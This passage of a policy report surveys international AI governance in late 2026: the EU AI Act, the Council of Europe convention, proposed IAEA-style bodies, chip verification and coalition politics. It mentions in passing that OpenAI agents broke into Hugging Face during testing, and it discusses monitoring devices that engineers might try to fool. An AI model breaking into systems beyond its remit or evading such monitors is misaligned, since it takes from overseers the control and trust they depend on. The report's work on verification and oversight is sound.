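| Who would pay | Voluntary donors | Members and approved donors | Buyers, with possible American financing |
| Who decides | Not settled | A Council with one vote per member | The US government and the companies |
| Duties to make frontier models safer | None in the plan | None specified | None required of buyers in general |

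How far the world divides into blocs depends on the part of the technology. Some countries, including Kenya and Serbia, have overlapping memberships, and a programmer can replace one open-weight model with another in days. But chips and data centres last for years, and American rules increasingly make their owners choose a side. As of 3 December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026).

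Technical standards could deepen the division less visibly. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will give its members a real choice or lead them to adopt Chinese standards in practice. If officials train on Chinese systems and write their purchasing rules around them, an American supplier may later have to redesign its product or leave the market. The American programme could create the same problem for Chinese suppliers. Common methods for testing safety would be worth keeping out of this contest, because AI systems can have dangerous abilities regardless of who built the data centre.

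The rivalry already weakens the bargain over safety. Neither power has made its general offer depend on a buyer's safety rules, and the first to do so would risk losing customers to the other. The UN could attach safety conditions without that risk, but it has no chips or models to withhold, and the fund apparently has no money.

### Whether spreading capacity lowers the risk

Different kinds of AI capacity affect risk differently. Investigators, incident teams and laboratories that can test a model in local languages make misuse and accidents more likely to be noticed. In a brief on capacity-building published on 22 November, the UN's scientific panel stressed the value of such tests, according to allAfrica. Computing power and open-weight models can support the same work, but they also give more people the means to cause harm.

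Suppose criminals in one country make 10 serious attempts to misuse AI each year and 10% succeed, so the country suffers one successful attack a year. A development programme then makes good models easier to obtain, which doubles the attempts to 20. If the programme also trains enough investigators to cut the success rate to 4%, the expected number of successful attacks falls to 0.8 a year. If it cuts the rate only to 6%, the number rises to 1.2. Because attempts double, the programme makes the country safer only if it more than halves the success rate.

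Assuming that attempts would double is probably too pessimistic for most aid programmes, because criminals can already download open-weight models or use a foreign service with a stolen credit card. If attempts rose only from 10 to 11, a success rate of 9% would be low enough to prevent any increase in attacks. The case for funding investigators and testing is therefore strong even if the aid also improves access. It also fits the 193-state example, in which helping only a few countries barely reduced the total danger.

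The argument is different for capacity on the scale of the Gulf purchases, because tens of thousands of advanced chips can support serious model development. Each new developer near the frontier adds another company that might neglect safety and another government whose consent a future agreement would need. The UN's proposed fund is far too small to create such developers. The largest transfers instead go to buyers that can pay for them, under agreements with clearer safeguards against the chips reaching China than against harm from the models.

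Brad Smith of Microsoft told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that it needed to spread faster in the Global South. The two statements are compatible if protection arrives with or before the models. Microsoft sells AI services, so it has a commercial interest in their spread. A donor seeking to lower the risk could pay first for incident teams, secure government systems and local testing, then for computing power that universities share under basic security rules. Many recipients would still put hospitals or electricity ahead of a testing laboratory, so a fund built on their consent would have to pay for some of these needs too.

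## Binding rules and verification

The UN's proposed fund and the American and Chinese offers of technology do not oblige frontier developers to make their models safer. Two European texts come closer to doing so. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty with signatories on four continents, has not taken effect. The European Union's AI Act already applies to American and Chinese developers, although their governments had no vote on it.

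### A treaty waiting for ratifications

The Council of Europe, which has 46 member states, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires each party to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). Governments must assess the risks of AI systems, give people a way to complain if a system violates their rights, and consider whether to ban some uses. The convention applies existing human rights to AI and creates no new ones, according to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024).

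The convention fully covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For all other companies, a government can either apply the convention's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles directly, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the principles through the AI Act, and a draft decision reproduced by EU Monitor would limit it to that Act and existing EU law. EU ratification therefore adds few duties for developers.

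The treaty leaves out much of what matters for advanced AI. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception would be hard to apply to a case like the break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was still testing. If such agents reached customers' personal data, the treaty would probably apply. If they took only software, a government could argue that it did not.

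On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 20 states and the EU as signatories to the convention, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states. None of the 27 EU countries has signed separately, so those three will probably have to come from the 15 member states outside the EU that have signed.

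If Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay all ratified the convention in December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027, and the EU would be the only party with a developer of advanced models. The United States is unlikely to ratify under a president who rejects global control of AI.

Even then, the treaty's enforcement would be mild, with no foreign inspectors or fines. Each party would report to a conference of all the parties within two years and appoint an independent national body to oversee compliance. The parties would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

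States that did not help draft the convention can join only by invitation, after it takes effect and with the consent of every existing party. The Council of Europe lists 11 non-member states that took part in the drafting, of which five were Latin American and none was African.

### How the EU reaches foreign developers

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Most foreign developers must also appoint a representative in the EU. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

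The Act lets the European Commission enforce these duties from August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order its withdrawal from the EU market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. No other international or regional arrangement for AI has a comparable penalty.

The EU did not ask the American or Chinese government to agree to its AI rules. Legally, it did not need their consent, because a government may decide what companies sell on its own territory, and a developer can avoid the rules by staying out of that market. Meta partly did so in 2025, when its licence for the Llama 4 models excluded people and companies based in the EU. But few developers want to give up a market of 450 million people, so this option is limited in practice.

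Consent is a harder question for countries that neither make the rules nor host the developer. A company that finds it cheaper to maintain one version of a model will sell Kenyans the version that European officials required. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this spread of EU rules through companies' decisions the "Brussels effect". Kenyans benefit from safety tests that their government did not pay for, but their government had no say in whether those tests would cover Swahili. The American order that withdrew Anthropic's models in June 2026 raised the same problem, but affected foreign users far more abruptly.

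Whether a government can make rules in this way depends on the size of its market. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also applies to foreign companies. Even the EU, despite its large market, is open to retaliation. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

The Act also generally does not cover a model that a company develops and uses only outside the EU and does not offer there. This gap matters for loss of control because European officials would have no power over such a model until it or its effects reached the EU.

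### Four designs for an international system

Proposals for a wider system differ mainly in whom they would inspect and how they would treat a state that broke the rules. The oldest idea is an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which OpenAI's founders suggested in 2023. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes certifying whole jurisdictions instead of companies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) compares four institutions, one of which would set standards and possibly monitor compliance. The strictest of these proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), would halt the training of more capable models.

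| Design | Who decides | Who is inspected | Penalty | Who must join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency like the IAEA | A board of governments, then the UN Security Council | States, through their chips and data centres | Sanctions, unless a permanent member vetoes them | The United States, China and other hosts of large data centres |
| Certified jurisdictions (Trager and colleagues) | An international organisation | National regulators | Loss of trade in AI products and chips | Enough markets and chip suppliers to make exclusion costly |
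| Standards organisation (Ho and colleagues) | Member states with expert advice | States or developers, if it monitors at all | Left open | The developers' home states |
| Halt to larger training runs (Scher and colleagues) | A coalition led by the United States and China | Chips, data centres and some research | Sanctions, with force as a last resort | The United States and China first |

IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material at sites a government has declared and compare the amounts with the government's records. If the agency's 35-member board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it reports the state to the Security Council. Iraq hid a weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and they learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency has since obtained wider powers, but only in states that accept them.

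Copying this arrangement for AI would favour the United States and China, because each could veto sanctions against itself. The nuclear powers that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty also accept inspections only at facilities they choose to offer. An AI agency with the same exemption could require inspections in most states, but not in those with the most chips.

Certification is a way to enforce rules without going through the Security Council. Trager and colleagues propose that an international organisation check whether each country's regulator enforces agreed standards on civilian AI. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries or to export chips to them. Aviation works partly like this. The UN's aviation agency audits national regulators, and the United States does its own assessments and does not let airlines add American routes while their home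 regulator fails.

This design is much less intrusive, because inspectors would visit a ministry instead of a company's servers. It also gives states a reason to join without a world government. But the trade penalty is harder to apply than a flight ban. Customs officers can identify an aircraft's country of registration but cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump. Once most goods involve some AI, a strict ban would stop nearly all trade with the offender, and a loose one would be easy to evade. Poor countries could also lose their certificates because their regulators lacked staff, so the plan would need to fund training.

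Ho and colleagues divide the work among four institutions so that a dispute over inspections need not stop everything else. Besides the standards organisation, they describe a commission of scientific experts, a partnership to widen access to advanced AI, and a joint project on safety research. The UN's scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report already do much of the commission's work. The UN's unfunded capacity-building plan covers some of the partnership's work, and the network of AI institutes does a little safety research. The standards organisation, which would have authority over developers, has no existing counterpart.

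Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Because the parties would not trust one another, they would track chips and check what the chips were doing. The proposal also restricts research that could reduce the computing needed to train dangerous models. That restriction is the hardest to defend, since inspectors would have to watch scientists as well as machines. But without it, better methods would gradually make the limit on computing ineffective. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, the limit would have to fall to about 6 × 10^22 operations within four years to stop the same model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

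### Checking what the chips are doing

Verification researchers concentrate on chips because large data centres are harder to hide than models, which are easy to copy. A cluster of 100,000 chips that each use 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, needs 140 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the building and its cooling equipment. A cluster of a thousand chips needs only 1.4 megawatts and would fit in an ordinary warehouse.

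Inspectors would begin by compiling a register of chips, and the chipmaker TSMC's factories are a natural place to start. Chips already sold would be harder to register, especially those smuggled into China, because their owners have no reason to declare them.

The inspectors would then have to learn what the chips are doing without exposing the developer's secrets. Yonadav Shavit, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), suggested that chips occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later submit a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would rerun short parts of the training on trusted computers and check that the results matched the fingerprints.

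Inspectors could examine a random sample of a country's registered chips rather than every one. If a forbidden training run used 2% of the chips, a sample of 150 would include at least one chip from the run about 95% of the time. If the run used only 0.1%, the same sample would include one 14% of the time, and inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 chips to restore the 95% chance. Sampling registered chips would not reveal a data centre full of smuggled ones.

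In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues recommend using several kinds of check and identify six largely independent approaches: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. If each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, all six together would miss fewer than 2% of violations. A secret site would have no monitoring devices and perhaps no working security features. If only the three human methods applied there, about 12% of violations would go undetected.

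Much of the verification equipment does not exist yet, and nobody has thoroughly tested the rest against a government determined to cheat. Governments could also use the devices to spy or to switch off a rival's data centres. American and Chinese officials each have good reason to refuse a device the other side built until engineers from both sides can examine it.

Rules about how a model behaves are even harder to verify than limits on computing. An inspector can count operations, but the AI institutes' joint exercises showed that scores for the same model can differ substantially between testers. A treaty could use computing power to decide which models need testing, then use the results of common tests to decide what happens next.

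### Finland, Norway and the call for control

Leaders of countries without the largest developers began asking for an international institution in September 2026. The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

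The leaders ask companies for "mandatory" measures, but companies cannot impose a legal duty on themselves. The leaders name no thresholds and do not say what states should do after convening. Testing before deployment would also come too late to prevent one danger they describe, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. The request to UN members is still notable because the Global Dialogue's co-chairs had reported no common position on who should test frontier models.

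Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the call on 21 September with 22 signatories from 20 countries (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The signatories included Finland's prime minister as well as its president, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the Commission (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The call remained open to other leaders.

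The original signatories included Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa. All three countries have also signed up to WAICO, which China leads, and Kazakhstan is one of its founders. This suggests that membership of a Chinese-led body does not prevent a government from supporting independent tests and verification. Five of the 20 countries belong to the G77, making the group wider than the G7 or the OECD.

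Neither the United States nor China signed. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) questioned whether global rules could be effective without them. Britain, France, Japan and India were also absent from the 21 September list.

On 9 November, France and five of the September signatories (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) signed a more detailed text. Ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, also signed this text, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories agreed to work on a common evaluation framework and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities set or recognise.

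A declaration of this kind can include American developers without the American government. But OpenAI's competent national authority is presumably in Washington, and if that authority requires little, OpenAI can comply strictly without doing much. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers were not among the first signatories.

### Red lines by the end of 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began at the UN in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international prohibitions, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including the chief scientist of OpenAI, the chief information security officer of Anthropic, and the Chinese developer Z.ai. The campaign therefore has support in both leading AI powers, the United States and China, though not from their governments.

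The organisers do not endorse a particular list. Their examples of what could be banned include letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, and developing systems that copy themselves without permission. Another is systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of them. Read literally, this last ban could prohibit any powerful open-weight model, because nobody can shut down every downloaded copy. It would be difficult to negotiate because the G77 wants more open-source AI.

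Enforcement would combine a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems, and an international body like the IAEA to verify compliance. The campaign's timetable is less ambitious than its headline demand. It hoped that by the end of 2026 either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or willing ministers would issue a statement launching them, with a treaty and working inspections to come later.

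As of early December 2026, no government is known to have opened negotiations on binding red lines. The Finnish and Norwegian call only asks states to "explore" an institution, and Guterres has only asked them to begin discussing a framework for managing risk. With less than four weeks left, governments will almost certainly miss the deadline.

### Starting without the United States and China

The campaign's organisers argue that determined smaller countries can make treaties without the great powers, and cite the bans on anti-personnel mines and nuclear weapons. Both treaties are in force, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear ban, so it has not required the destruction of any warheads. The mine ban has had more effect because its members had mines to destroy.

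Finland left the mine ban in January 2026 because it feared Russia, which had never joined. Estonia and Latvia had left shortly before. Eight months after Finland left, all three countries signed the call on frontier AI. Their governments support international rules, but they gave up a binding one that a threatening neighbour had not joined. A state that limited its own AI while its rivals continued could face the same pressure to drop its limits.

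The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better precedent for starting with incomplete membership. It took effect in 1970 without China and France, which joined in 1992, but its initial members included the United States and the Soviet Union, which had nearly all the warheads. An AI agreement without the United States and China would cover at most about 10% of the computing power in the largest known clusters. If risk is proportional to computing power, even halving the risk from that share would reduce the total by at most about 5%.

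Smaller states would therefore need to influence developers outside their borders. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori et al., 2025) proposes that a coalition of such states put pressure on the superpowers. Their leverage would depend heavily on the coalition's size. Suppose a country earns 100 points from selling AI abroad and strict safety rules would cost it 15. If the coalition buys 10% of those exports, a ban would cost the country 10 points, so it would lose less by accepting the ban than by complying. If the coalition buys 20%, a ban would cost 20 points, and complying would be cheaper. The calculation also changes if the country can retaliate with tariffs, or if coalition members need its models more than it needs their money.

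Control of the chip supply could add to that pressure. The Netherlands, which signed both calls, is home to ASML. Refusing to supply or service ASML's chip-making machines would hurt developers everywhere within a few years. It would also hurt the coalition's own members, and the United States could respond by withholding American components that ASML needs. A Dutch government would be unlikely to take that risk for a treaty that Washington opposed.

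A coalition could still begin the work that does not depend on the United States or China. Its members could adopt the same safety tests, require reports of incidents on their own territory, and refuse to buy models that independent evaluators have not examined. They could also build and test monitoring devices. The United Arab Emirates, which signed the September call, would be a useful place to try them, because G42 must already meet security and reporting conditions to buy tens of thousands of American chips there. If American and Chinese engineers tried to fool the devices and failed, their governments would have one less reason to refuse inspections.

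A cap on the most capable models cannot start with the smaller states alone, because the leading developers would continue their work in the United States and China, and some of the companies under the cap might move there. Both powers would have to be among the founders. Their talks have so far produced an incident channel, which still lacks a public definition of an incident.
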